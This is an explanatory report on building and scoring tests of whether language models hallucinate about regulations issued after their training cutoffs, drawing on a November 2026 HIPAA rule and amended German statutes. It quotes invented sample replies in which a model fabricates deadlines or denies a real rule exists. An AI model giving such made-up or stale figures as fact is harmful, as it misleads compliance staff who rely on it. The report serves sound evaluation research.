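# Testing language models for hallucination on regulations published after their training data ends

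## Why newly published rules make a useful test

Developers train large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, on text collected up to a certain date. Regulations and technical standards keep changing after that date, and people still ask models about them. The answers sometimes contain false or unsupported content presented as fact, which researchers call hallucination. An evaluator can test for it by asking about a rule published after the training data ends and comparing the answer with the official text.

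On 19 November 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a rule on patients' access to their medical records. It amends the Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, which governs how clinics, hospitals and insurers handle health information. Clinics have had 30 days to answer a patient's request for records. Under the new rule they get 15, plus one extension of up to 30 if they explain the delay to the patient in writing, which makes 45 at most, according to the National Law Review's *HIPAA Privacy Final Rule Changes*. Suppose that in December 2026 a compliance officer puts this question to a model that has no access to search:

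> Under the HIPAA Privacy Rule changes that HHS published in November 2026, what is the longest a clinic may take to act on a patient's request for records, including any extension?

The model could reply in five ways. The examples are invented.

| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | "45 calendar days: 15, plus one extension of up to 30." |
| Abstention | "I have no information about a rule published in November 2026, so I can't say. The Federal Register will have the text." |
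| Stale answer | "60 days: 30, plus one extension of 30." |
| Fabrication | "25 days: 20, plus a 5-day extension that the clinic must register with HHS." |
| Denial | "HHS has published no such rule. The changes it proposed in 2021 are still pending." |

The stale answer was right under the earlier version of the rule, which allowed 30 days plus a 30-day extension, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2020). This error is dangerous because an officer who checks it against old guidance will find it confirmed. No text supports the fabrication. The denial would have been accurate as late as June 2026, when The HIPAA Journal's *Final Rule Implementing Proposed HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes Edges Closer* described the rule as still forthcoming. It may do the most harm if it persuades the officer to stop looking.

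Real replies do not always fit neatly into the table's categories. A model might write that it does not know the November rule but that the limit used to be 60 days. This counts as an abstention, because a reply is stale only if it presents the old figure as current.

### What the model can have read

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for that model, and Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for all four of the company's current models. For each of these five models, the HIPAA rule is a post-cutoff document, meaning one first published after the model's training cutoff. The label depends on the model, because some later model will be trained on the rule and many commentaries on it. For that model, the officer's question will be an ordinary test of knowledge.

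A single cutoff date doesn't fully describe where a model's knowledge ends. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) page lists both a "training data cutoff" and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Fable 5.1, both fall in June 2026. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5, the same page lists a reliable knowledge cutoff of February 2025, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists a training data cutoff of July 2025. If a rule was published between those dates, in April 2025, Haiku 4.5 might have seen a few early news stories about it, or nothing, so an evaluator could conclude very little from a right or wrong answer. It is safer to test with rules published after the later date.

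The officer's model was working closed-book, from memory alone. In an open-book test, the evaluator supplies the text, a document store or web search. A model that fails the HIPAA question in an open-book test did not find or read the rule. The closed-book test instead shows whether the model can detect that it lacks the answer. This still matters in a product with a search tool, because a model with high confidence in the 60-day limit may not search.

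### Fixing the right answer

The gold answer, which an evaluator treats as correct, should come from the official text because professional summaries can differ from it. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Changes To Speed Patient Access, Support Coordinated Care* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives 18 January 2027 as the effective date of a HIPAA rule. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress from its audit office, gives 19 January. The published rule gives the same date, with a note that it is 60 days after publication. Sixty days after the 19 November publication is actually 18 January, so the firm may have calculated the date itself. An evaluator who used the firm's date would mark the official date as wrong.

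A gold answer also needs an as-of date, so that it can be judged against the law as it stood on that date. For the HIPAA rule, the National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy* (2026) gives three dates: publication on 19 November 2026, effect on 19 January 2027, and compliance with most requirements by 19 July 2027. If the officer's question left out November and asked only how long a clinic may take, with an as-of date of 5 December 2026, the gold answer would be 60 days. That reply was out of date for the original question, but it is correct here because the new rule, with its 45-day limit, has not yet taken effect.

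Without a date or a named legal text, the question hardly has a single answer between January and July 2027. The new text will be in effect, but HHS will not penalize anyone for breaching the new requirements before the July date, as the National Law Review's *Focus on Access to PHI* explains. So a good probe (a question written to test whether a model answers correctly, abstains or makes up an answer) specifies the legal text or the date, and preferably both.

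### Not knowing and not being willing

Models decline to answer for more than one reason. Asked the HIPAA question, a model might reply that it cannot give legal advice and that the officer should see a lawyer. That reply doesn't show whether the model could have stated the rule. A question about a new limit on a toxic chemical might also trigger a safety refusal, even if the model could have stated the limit.

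Researchers have used the word "abstention" both for replies that admit uncertainty or a lack of knowledge and for refusals on safety or policy grounds. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines it as refusing to answer a query and includes refusals "due to potential harm". In *AbstentionBench*, a test collection drawn from 20 datasets, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) exclude refusals based on policy, safety or copyright. They count a reply as an abstention if it refrains from answering directly, for instance by admitting a lack of knowledge, expressing uncertainty or pointing out what can't be answered from the question as written. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, argues for scoring the two kinds separately, because a combined score would confound a gap in ability with a safety policy.

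For tests on regulations, the useful definition of abstention is the narrow one, which counts only replies that decline because the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Under a broader definition, a model whose developer trained it to be cautious about legal topics would be mistaken for one that can detect gaps in its knowledge.

### What regulations offer an evaluator

An evaluator could use any recent fact, but regulations have the advantage that governments publish them with a date and a number and keep them where anyone can check them. The US government publishes its rules in a daily journal, the Federal Register. HHS's *HIPAA Privacy Rule To Support Reproductive Health Care Privacy* (2024), an earlier amendment, begins on page 32976 of volume 89, in the issue of 26 April 2024, under document number 2024-08503. A reader who doubts a gold answer taken from it can open the page for free.

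Questions about new rules also often have exact answers. In November 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, raised the asset ceiling below which an investment adviser counts as a small entity from $25 million to $1 billion (Almazora, 2026, *SEC finalizes $1B small-entity threshold for RIAs*). Marking a model's reply about the new ceiling takes no legal judgment, because $1 billion is correct, $25 million is out of date, and a figure such as $500 million is made up.

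Amended rules are also useful because a wrong figure can often be traced to its source. On the HIPAA question, 60 days points to the old rule and 30 days to the 2021 proposal, which would have allowed 15 days plus a 15-day extension. The proposal was never law, so 30 days still counts as a fabrication here.

Another way to write questions that a model cannot answer is to invent their subject. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) asks models about things that do not exist, such as an animal called *Penapis lusitanica*. Training data differs between models, and invented names avoid the need to work out what each model was trained on. But a model can correctly reply that an invented animal does not exist, while the same reply about a real new rule would be false. Unlike invented documents, real post-cutoff documents can therefore show whether a model confuses never having heard of something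 with that thing not existing.

Bang and colleagues would not accept a test on new regulations as a hallucination test without some adjustment. They define hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data or the model's input, and they hold that benchmarks relying on real-time knowledge measure factual accuracy instead. By that definition, the 60-day reply is a factual error but not a hallucination, because it accurately repeats what the model learned. This seems a good reason to count stale answers separately from fabrications. It is a weaker reason to give up the test, because the test also catches fabrications such as the 25-day limit in the table, which has no basis in the old rule or the new one.

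### What makes them awkward

Delayed application dates complicate the test, and so do drafts, because a model may have learned a proposal and report its contents as law. Amendments also cause difficulty because they change some provisions and leave related ones as they were. For example, the November HIPAA rule does not change the separate HIPAA Security Rule, but some descriptions call it a "security" update, as the National Law Review notes. HHS proposed changes to the Security Rule in 2025 but has not finalized them. A well-informed reader could therefore take a question about "the new HIPAA security requirements" to mean either the November rule or the proposed changes.

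A rule can also differ from the order it implements. On 3 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on customs enforcement that proposed barring foreign importers from making informal entries, a simplified procedure for small shipments. US Customs and Border Protection issued an interim rule to implement the order on 6 November, but it still lets qualifying foreign importers make informal entries, according to *U.S. Customs Issues Interim Final Rule Updating Requirements for Importers of Record* (National Law Review, 2026). The order came after GPT-6 Astra's training cutoff but possibly just before that of the current Claude models. A model trained on the order but not the rule could therefore reason carefully and still wrongly conclude that foreign importers cannot make informal entries.

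Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization sell many of their technical standards, so an evaluator may not be free to print the passage behind a gold answer, and readers have to pay to check it. The paywall probably also keeps many older editions out of training data. If a model never learned the old edition, an evaluator can conclude little when it doesn't answer questions about the new one.

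### Why accuracy is the wrong measure, and what controls add

When a model is asked about a document published after its training cutoff and isn't given the text, declining to answer is normally the best reply. The model has no legitimate source for the 45-day limit, so if it produced the figure anyway, the evaluator would have to suspect a lucky guess or a leak of the text into its training data. Accuracy is almost useless as a measure here, because a model that abstains on every question gets the same score of zero as one that invents a deadline every time. Bang and colleagues make the same complaint about simple correctness checks, which mark both refusals and made-up answers as wrong.

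The evaluator can measure how often the model abstains when it lacks the relevant knowledge, and what kind of error it makes when it doesn't abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues treat abstention as the correct reply in the "Stale" category of their collection, which holds questions about events after a model's training. How many points to deduct for a wrong answer is a separate decision.

If a test rewards abstention, a program that answers "I don't know" to every question would score perfectly on a set made up only of post-cutoff questions. Ravikumar calls a leaderboard topped by such a system "useless as a capability signal".

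The remedy is to mix in answerable controls, which are similar questions whose answers the model could have learned. For the HIPAA probe, a control could be "Under the Privacy Rule as it stood in January 2025, what is the longest a clinic may take to act on a patient's request for records, counting any extension?" The correct answer is 60 days, a limit that was public for years before any current model's cutoff. A model that answers 60 days to the control and abstains on the probe has separated what it knows from what it doesn't. A model that abstains on both may just be reluctant to answer, or may never have learned much about HIPAA. If a model answers 60 days to both, its answer to the probe is out of date, and the control shows that the figure came from the old rule.

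Other benchmarks also check whether models decline questions they should be able to answer. For some of their mathematics and science items, Kirichenko and colleagues paired the original problem, which a model should answer, with a copy that lacks necessary context, which it should decline. Bang and colleagues wrote questions from Wikipedia pages, which most leading models have presumably been trained on, and recorded how often a model wrongly claimed not to know the answer.

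Controls only work if they are about as obscure as the probes. If the HIPAA control had been about the year Congress passed the Act, a model could answer it, decline anything more detailed, and appear to distinguish old rules from new ones without using their dates. With well-matched questions, an evaluator can compare coverage, the share of questions a system answers instead of abstaining. Coverage should be high on the controls and close to zero on the probes.

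## Showing that the model has not seen the document and cannot guess the answer

The HIPAA question tests for hallucination only if the model has not read the rule and the answer is hard to guess. If the answer is easy to guess, a model that invents a deadline will often be right, and the evaluator will count the invention as a correct answer. Researchers have checked both conditions in other subjects and found that question sets often do not meet them.

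### Where a model's knowledge stops

Testers usually start from the developer's stated cutoff, but it can be off by months. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) estimated the cutoffs of 35 models independently. They had a language model draft questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025, then selected by hand 1,713 whose answers were hard to predict before the event. For example, they kept a question about the date of an actor's death but excluded one about the date of Cinco de Mayo. Each model answered every question and was told to write "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. A language-model grader scored each reply from 0 to 2 against the gold answer. The researchers then ordered the scores by event date and used an algorithm to find the dates at which the average score shifted.

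For more than half of the models, the algorithm found two or more such dates. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025 fits the second drop but not the first. Pęzik and colleagues think these partial cutoffs may come from separate phases of training, with a large body of text up to one date and less text after it. The dates differed more for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The developer's cutoff was July 2024, the measured drop came in September 2023, and the model's answer when asked was September 2021.

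Another possible explanation for the early drops is that the questions get harder from February 2023 on. More than a dozen of the models, from nine developers, show a drop that month, and it would be strange for so many companies to have changed their training data at the same point. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) checked for this by comparing models' forecasts of real events with those of people on Metaculus, a forecasting website. GPT-5.1's error jumped at September 2024 and DeepSeek-V3.2's at January 2025, in each case the model's own cutoff, while the human forecasters found the earlier and later questions about equally hard. Training is the likely cause if a drop comes at a different date for each model, but if it comes at the same date for all of them, the questions are the first thing to suspect.

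An evaluator choosing a rule to ask about should go by the last drop, since a model knows part of what happened between the first drop and the last. Even after the last drop, the model may still have some knowledge. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), a benchmark for people who test financial strategies on past data, places a model's actual cutoff at the last quarter in which its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above the midpoint between chance and its accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020. If chance is 25% and accuracy on those facts is 85%, the midpoint is 55%. The next quarter would then count as past the cutoff even if the model averaged 50%, twice the chance rate. A rule published a few weeks after an estimated cutoff is therefore a poor choice.

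Repeated "I don't know" replies don't prove that a model lacks the information either. Developers may train a model to decline questions about events after a declared date even if its training data runs later, so Pęzik and colleagues tracked refusals separately from scores.

The documents have to be new to the model, because an evaluator can't make a newer model ignorant of a rule by telling it to pretend the rule doesn't exist yet. The forecasting study measured error as the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. Models told to ignore what they knew had an average error of 0.11 on questions from before their cutoffs and 0.24 on questions from after them. Human forecasters did about equally well on both sets, with errors of 0.232 and 0.243, so the models were evidently still using the answers. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026)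 found the same weakness in GPT, Gemini and Claude models on tasks that included stock prices and the dates of unexpected events.

### Asking the model what it knows

A more direct check is to ask the model about each item. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) did this in two stages for *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, because they needed false claims about events missing from GPT-4o-mini's training data, which ends in October 2023.

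They began with 20 news topics that had developments after the model's cutoff. They asked the model when each event happened, whether it had reliable knowledge of the topic, which facts it could recall, and how confident it was on a scale of 1 to 5. They kept eight topics, including the 2024 Paris Olympics and the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore. For these, the model reported no reliable knowledge, recalled no specific facts and gave a confidence of 1. They excluded the other 12 because the model reported reliable knowledge from before its cutoff. Several of these were long-running subjects, such as climate change and COVID-19, which the model could know about despite the recent developments.

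Another model then wrote 800 false claims about the eight remaining topics. GPT-4o-mini judged each claim true, false or uncertain and named the basis for its verdict:

| Stated basis | Number of claims |
|---|---|
| No reliable basis | 398 |
| General knowledge of the topic | 370 |
| Resemblance to a known conspiracy theory | 31 |
| Specific facts recalled from training | 1 |

Even when an event is new to a model, the model may be able to judge nearly half of the claims about it from background knowledge. For example, a model can reject a claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips without any news from the Forum's 2024 meeting. The model reported having no basis to judge 17% of the claims about that meeting, compared with 55% to 63% for the Olympics and the bridge. Claims about a new rule on a familiar subject, such as medical privacy, are probably more like the Forum claims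 in this respect.

Both stages rely on the model's own account, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. Some evidence suggests that this account is informative. When GPT-4o-mini rated the believability of claims on a seven-point scale, it rated true claims 1.27 points higher than false claims it had attributed to general knowledge, but only 0.28 points higher than false claims for which it had reported no basis.

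Results from a second model give more reason to doubt the claim-level check. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a cutoff of January 2025, so its training data could cover the 2024 events. Yet it reported no basis for 105 of the 240 false claims used in the main experiment, while GPT-4o-mini, whose training data ends more than a year earlier, reported no basis for 108. Guo and colleagues explain that nobody had ever circulated the false claims, so a model can lack a basis for one even if it knows the event well.

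A worse problem for a hallucination test is that the first stage can remove items the model would fail. A model prone to invention might well report reliable knowledge of the November HIPAA rule, and the evaluator would then discard that item. This didn't hurt Guo and colleagues, who wanted unfamiliar claims for a different experiment. An evaluator of hallucination can borrow their questions but should compare the facts the model gives with the official text, since wrong facts are a reason to keep the item.

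### Dating the answer

Question sets also contain mistakes. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) uses 784 questions to study how small models make things up, and labels 488 of them post-cutoff. An automated web-search audit of 400 of these later flagged 22 items with wrong gold answers or false premises, 43 ambiguous items and 63 groups of near-duplicates. According to the dates recorded in the set, 107 items labeled post-cutoff had answers that predate the stated cutoff of September 2024, 74 of them by more than a month. These counts are rough because nobody has verified the audit and Kazei warns that some of the recorded dates are also wrong.

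Errors like these distort results, because an evaluator who trusts the post-cutoff label would attribute every correct answer to luck. Qwen3-1.7B, the main model in the study, correctly answered 19.5% of the questions labelled post-cutoff, and 42% of those in science. Kazei attributes the science figure to a few questions about companies such as OpenAI and SpaceX, whose answers the model had apparently learned late in training. Misdated questions may explain some of the other correct answers.

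A document published after a model's cutoff can still be a bad source. *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) has 480 multiple-choice questions based on the websites of regulators and professional bodies. The researchers compared each model's accuracy on sources from before and after its cutoff to see whether it had memorized them. Of the 15 models, 14 did as well or better on the later sources. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 72.6% on those and 51.0% on the earlier ones. This evidence is weak because the researchers could date fewer than half of the questions, many only by a rough estimate for a whole website, and GPT-5.4 had just three later questions.

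Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the models were applying general professional knowledge. Another possible explanation is that new pages repeat old rules. A workplace safety page from last month can state a decades-old exposure limit, which a model could know without having seen the page. An evaluator should therefore check when the answer first became true, as well as when the page was published. The question should ask about something the new rule changed, such as the 45-day limit, and not a definition that the amendment did not change.

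The relevant date is the earliest one on which the answer was public. For *BioStudyBench*, a set of tasks based on new biomedical studies, Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026) checked preprint servers, journals' online editions and print issues for the first appearance of each paper, and excluded 95 candidates because a preprint had come out earlier. Regulations also have early versions, such as press releases, drafts and advance copies on an agency's website. The worked question set on the EU AI Act covers these.

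### How far guessing can go

Li and colleagues also tested how well a model can predict new findings without seeing any data. They gave GPT-6 Sol, without tools, a neutrally worded research question from each of 2,131 papers that first appeared between July and September 2026, after the model's training cutoff. The model had to predict the effect's direction, statistical significance and size, and report whether it knew the finding.

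| What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Findings that the model reported not knowing | 85% |
| Direction and significance matched, where the paper found an effect | 83% |
| The same, counting only findings that the model reported not knowing | 81% |
| Direction and significance matched, where the paper found no effect | 16% |
| Numeric estimates inside the paper's 95% confidence interval | 52% |

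A better explanation than leaks into the training data is that published findings are predictable. Of the 1,774 papers that Li and colleagues could score on direction and significance, 1,673 reported an effect, so a model that predicts one will usually be right. GPT-6 Sol predicted one even for 61% of the papers that found none. Leaks would probably have made papers from July easier than papers from September, but the match rate for papers that found an effect stayed between 82% and 85% in all three months.

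New regulations are probably predictable in a similar way. Agencies tend to raise money thresholds as prices rise, and to postpone start dates that industry says it can't meet. Anyone who has followed the debate over patients' access to records would guess that a new deadline is shorter than the old one. An evaluator would therefore learn very little from a question about only the direction of the change.

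Li and colleagues used GPT-6 Sol's guesses to filter findings, moving those it had predicted down the list, and ended up with 25 tasks. Models with no access to the data still passed between 24% and 51% of them. So filtering by one model's guesses doesn't make questions unguessable, and evaluators should report the score models get by guessing alongside the main result.

### Working out the guessing rate

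Let *g* be the probability that an answer the model invents matches the gold answer. If a model invents answers to 100 questions, the evaluator will see about 100 × (1 − *g*) errors and mistake the correct answers for knowledge. *g* depends mostly on the type of question.

For yes/no questions, suppose that a share *y* of the gold answers are "yes" and that the model says "yes" with probability *m*. Then

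*g* = *ym* + (1 − *y*)(1 − *m*).

If half of the gold answers are "yes", *g* is 50% however often the model answers "yes", and half of its made-up answers will be marked correct. If 80% are "yes" and the model always answers "yes", *g* rises to 80%. Readers need to compare yes/no results, such as those on German statutes in the next section, with this baseline.

If a model can rule out *e* of the *n* options in a multiple-choice question, its rate of correct guesses is 1/(*n* − *e*). The questions in ORQA have six options, so the rate is 16.7% if the model can't rule any out. Two of the six are always "all of the above" and "none of the above", and a model that correctly rules out both has a rate of 25%. To limit guessing, Krishnan and colleagues rejected questions that three smaller models all answered correctly and questions with an option that background knowledge could eliminate. Having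 options still seems to help, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.4% with them and 53.1% when it had to write its own answer. In a question about an amended rule, the old figure is easier to rule out if the wording reveals that the figure has changed.

Round numbers are easier to guess than they look, because deadlines come in a few common lengths. Suppose, purely for illustration, that agencies set 30% of limits at 30 days, 20% at 60, 15% each at 15 and 45, and 10% each at 10 and 90. If an ignorant model guesses in the same proportions, the chance of a match is the sum of the squares:

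*g* = 0.30² + 0.20² + 2 × 0.15² + 2 × 0.10² = 0.195.

That is about one in five. If the question reveals that the new limit is under 60 days, only 10, 15, 30 and 45 days remain, and the same calculation gives about 30%. Asking for two details lowers the rate. If a model had a one-in-five chance of guessing the basic HIPAA limit and the same chance of guessing its extension, and the two guesses were independent, it would get both right one time in 25.

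An arbitrary figure is even harder to guess. If a model can narrow a fee down to 500 equally likely dollar amounts, its guess will be exactly right 0.2% of the time. But if the grader accepts anything within $25, 51 amounts count as correct and the rate rises to about 10%. Tolerance also helps to explain why half of GPT-6 Sol's numeric estimates passed, since a confidence interval can be wide. Some figures only look arbitrary. For example, a model could guess the HIPAA rule's effective date by adding 60 days, a common interval, to its publication date. The guess would be one day off, so a grader that allowed a day's error would mark it as correct.

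These calculations rest on assumptions about how models guess. An evaluator can instead measure the guessing rate with a model that cannot have seen the rule. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep, cannot have been trained on a rule published after its release. Pęzik and colleagues note that release dates are less reliable for models available only through a company's servers. The evaluator gives the older model the probes, tells it to make its best guess instead of abstaining, and repeats each question several times. The share of correct replies is an estimate of *g*.

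Suppose that this gives 20% on a set of 40 probes. A newer model that is just as ignorant should get about eight right when forced to guess, and would get 13 or more by luck only about 4% of the time. If it gets 22 right, or 55%, it has probably seen some of the material. Let *s* be the share of answers that it knows. Its accuracy should be *s* + (1 − *s*)*g*, so

*s* = (0.55 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.44.

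The set would then be unsuitable for that model.

The older model may also be worse at guessing than the model under test. Guessing ability varies, with scores from 24% to 51% on Li and colleagues' tasks, so it's better to try several old models and use the highest rate. Even if a model gets none of 60 separate questions right, its true rate could still be as high as 5%. Careful selection of questions may also leave a guess rate of a few percent. Pęzik and colleagues examined one model's replies to 252 questions about events after its cutoff. Twenty replies (7.9%) got full marks, which they attributed to guesses and grader errors. They also found that a few guessable questions had survived their manual selection, including one about which of two tennis players had won a semifinal.

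### What to record for each item

An evaluator who writes down the following details for every probe can defend it later, or drop it when a newer model arrives.

| Record | Entry for the HIPAA deadline question |
|---|---|
| Official publication date, and the first date on which the answer was public anywhere | 19 November 2026; search HHS's website for an earlier release |
| Earlier and proposed values | 60 days under the old rule; 30 days in the 2021 proposal |
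| Gold answer, with the passage that supports it | 45 days; quote the amended text |
| As-of date, or the legal text that the question names | The rule published in November 2026 |
| Who checked the gold answer against the official text, and when | Name and date |
| Each model's claimed cutoff, and a measured one if it exists | GPT-6 Astra, 30 April 2026; current Claude models, June 2026 |
| Facts about the rule that each model recalled, and whether they were right | Reply and verdict |
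| Guessing rate, and the method behind it | 20% to 30% on the illustrative figures above; replace with a measurement |
| Other items that share the answer or give it away | Any question that mentions the 15-day limit or the 30-day extension |

Each model needs its own entry for the claimed cutoff. For the eight models that Li and colleagues tested, developers gave cutoffs ranging from September 2025 for Qwen3.8 27B to June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5. Li and colleagues used only papers that appeared after the latest of these dates, so every paper was a post-cutoff document for all eight models.

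## Questions built from amended German statutes

When a legislature amends a provision, an evaluator can write a case that comes out differently under the old and new versions. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) built 312 such questions from six German statutes and used 115 of them to test how models answer when the law has changed since the models were trained. The questions describe a dispute and give its date without mentioning the amendment, so the model has to work out which version of the law applies.

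Ordinary legal questions would not test whether a model hallucinates about regulations published after its training data ends. GerLayQA, an earlier German collection, pairs about 21,000 questions from an online forum with lawyers' answers, but it excludes every question whose statute had since changed. A model with out-of-date knowledge could therefore answer every question in it.

### From two versions to one question

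The researchers had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, write the questions in four steps:

1. Pick at random a provision with a version that took effect after 1 November 2024, the date the researchers used as the cutoff.
2. Pair that version with the one immediately before it.
3. Check that the two differ in substance, for example in a right, a requirement, a deadline or an amount. If the change is only editorial, pick another provision.
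4. Write a case whose facts fall after the change, so that the right answer depends on the new version.

Random selection also steers the set away from textbook examples and landmark cases, which models have probably seen many times.

One question is whether a tenant's objection to a notice to leave was formally valid. The tenant received the notice on 10 February 2025 and objected by email ten days later, on grounds of hardship. The landlord rejected the objection because it was not a letter signed by hand.

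The answer depends on section 574b of the German Civil Code. Until the end of 2024, it required written form, which in German law means a handwritten signature, so the email would have failed and the answer would have been "no". Since 1 January 2025, it has required only text form, meaning a legible statement on a durable medium that names the sender. An email meets that requirement, so the answer is now "yes".

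Anyone can check this gold answer against published sources. The Bundesrat's *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024), an official print of Germany's Fourth Bureaucracy Relief Act as parliament passed it, replaces "schriftlich" (in writing) with "in Textform" (in text form) in the first sentence of section 574b. By default, the act's changes take effect at the start of the quarter after publication. The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024), the version in the federal law gazette, appeared on 29 October 2024, so the default date is 1 January 2025. The legal publisher Haufe reports the same change and date.

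### Effective dates and publication dates

The gazette published the act three days before the study's cutoff of 1 November 2024. The new tenancy rule took effect after the cutoff, but the text of the act containing it was already public, so the act is not a post-cutoff document. The generator's first step uses only the date a version took effect.

This matters for Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of the two models tested on these questions. Anthropic gives the end of October 2024 as the model's knowledge cutoff but says its training data includes public web pages through November 2024. That data could have included the act and commentary on it. If the model still applied the old rule, the reason may be that the old text was common in its training data and the new one appeared only a few times. That is a different failure from having no training data on the new text.

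The problem may affect many of the 115 questions because the act amended four of the six statutes in the study: the Civil Code, the Commercial Code, the Fiscal Code and the Income Tax Act. Prior and colleagues also found too few statutory changes after November 2024 to build a harder set with several provisions per question. An evaluator who repeats the method should check when each amending act first became public.

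Transitional rules can also make a gold answer wrong. The same act relaxed the form required for long commercial leases, but according to the text in the Bundesgesetzblatt, the old rule applied to leases from before 2025 until 1 January 2026, unless the parties amended them sooner. The old rule therefore governs a March 2025 dispute over an unamended shop lease signed in 2023, even though the new rule is already in force. A generator that compares only effective dates would get this case wrong.

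### Why the researchers used an unofficial source

Prior and colleagues took the old and new versions from buzer.de, a privately run website that publishes consolidated German statutes, which are texts with all amendments incorporated. Germany has no authoritative public archive of past versions. Prior, Hof and colleagues (2025) explain in *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes* that the government's website shows only current texts and is sometimes late in updating them. The site had still not incorporated the changes from one data protection act more than 14 months after the act took effect. The gazette is authoritative but prints only the instructions for changing a text, such as an instruction to replace "schriftlich" in section 574b.

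Rebuilding old versions from those instructions is slow, and language models can't yet do it reliably. When Prior, Hof and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini apply 908 amendments, only half of the results matched the reference text exactly. Courts sometimes apply outdated versions too. In October 2019 a court in Baden-Württemberg banned evening matches at a new football stadium, relying on noise limits that a revised regulation had replaced two years earlier.

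An unofficial source is good enough for finding candidates, as long as the evaluator checks each gold answer against the gazette.

### What the reviewers rejected

Two senior law students and a fully qualified lawyer reviewed all 697 question-and-answer pairs that the generator produced for the whole benchmark. They accepted 312, or 45%. The table gives the four main reasons for rejection, each with an example invented for this report and based on the 2024 act.

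| Reason for rejection | Example |
|---|---|
| The change was only editorial | The act corrects the spelling of "Konossemente" (bills of lading) in the Commercial Code |
| The question contained several independent questions | It also asks whether the landlord's notice was valid |
| Both versions led to the same result | The tenant objects in a signed letter, which satisfies the old rule and the new one |
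| The gold answer contained a legal error | It applies the new rule on form to a shop lease signed in 2023 |

If both versions of a statute lead to the same result, a model that knows only the old law still gets the outcome right, and the evaluator mistakes an outdated answer for current knowledge. Editorial changes got through even though the generator had instructions to exclude them. More than half of the pairs failed review, so an unreviewed set would have been of little use.

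Of the 312 accepted questions, 115 concern post-cutoff amendments. In the other 197, an older version of the statute governs the case instead. The researchers later noticed that 39 of the 312 tested the same amendment as another question, with different facts. They kept these to see whether a model's scores stay stable when the facts change, so the set contains less independent evidence than its size suggests.

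### Four marks for each answer

A language-model grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, compared each reply with the gold answer and gave it four marks between 0 and 1:

- **Outcome:** is the legal conclusion right?
- **Reasoning:** does the reply derive the conclusion correctly?
- **Legal basis:** does it identify the right provisions?
- **Version:** does it apply the right version of them?

These invented replies to the tenancy question show why one mark would not be enough.

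| Reply | Outcome | Reasoning | Legal basis | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes. Section 574b now requires only text form, and an email is enough." | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| "No. Section 574b requires written form, so the tenant had to sign by hand." | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| "Yes. Section 574b requires written form, and an email counts as written." | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
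| "Yes. Section 574b lets tenants object in any form, even by telephone." | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

The "no" is a stale answer, marked as the right provision in the wrong version. The reply that treats an email as written form applies the old rule but misreads it, and so reaches the correct outcome through two errors. The reply about the telephone is a fabrication. A grader who marked only the outcome would rate three of the four replies equally good.

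The version mark doesn't distinguish an outdated answer from a fabricated one, since both fail it. The grader could easily tell them apart by also recording whether the reply matches the old text, which is on file for every question.

To check the grader, a legal expert independently marked 192 replies to 48 of the questions. The two sets of marks differed by 0.12 on average. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.75 overall. It was highest for outcome, at 0.86, and lowest for legal basis, at 0.55, where the marker has more room for judgment. Agreement was also lower for replies written from memory or with web search (0.59 to 0.64) than for replies based on retrieved statutes (0.73 to 0.81). The marks for replies written from memory, which matter most in a hallucination test, are therefore among the less reliable.

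### Right outcomes for the wrong reasons

ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered the 115 post-cutoff questions closed-book, with web search, and with retrieval from a store of dated statutes. The table shows the percentage of replies that earned full marks on each criterion, and the number of refusals.

| Model and setting | Outcome | Reasoning | Legal basis | Version | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
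| ChatGPT-5.1, closed-book | 40% | 0% | 3% | 14% | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1, web search | 47% | 3% | 3% | 17% | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1, dated retrieval | 83% | 50% | 47% | 75% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, closed-book | 24% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, web search | 63% | 17% | 19% | 56% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, dated retrieval | 87% | 51% | 50% | 70% | 0 |

In the closed-book test, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 46 of the 115 questions but never earned full marks for its reasoning. Prior and colleagues explain that many questions have only two possible outcomes, such as lawful or unlawful, and are easy to guess. Grading only the outcomes would have given the model a score of 40% and overstated its knowledge of the new law.

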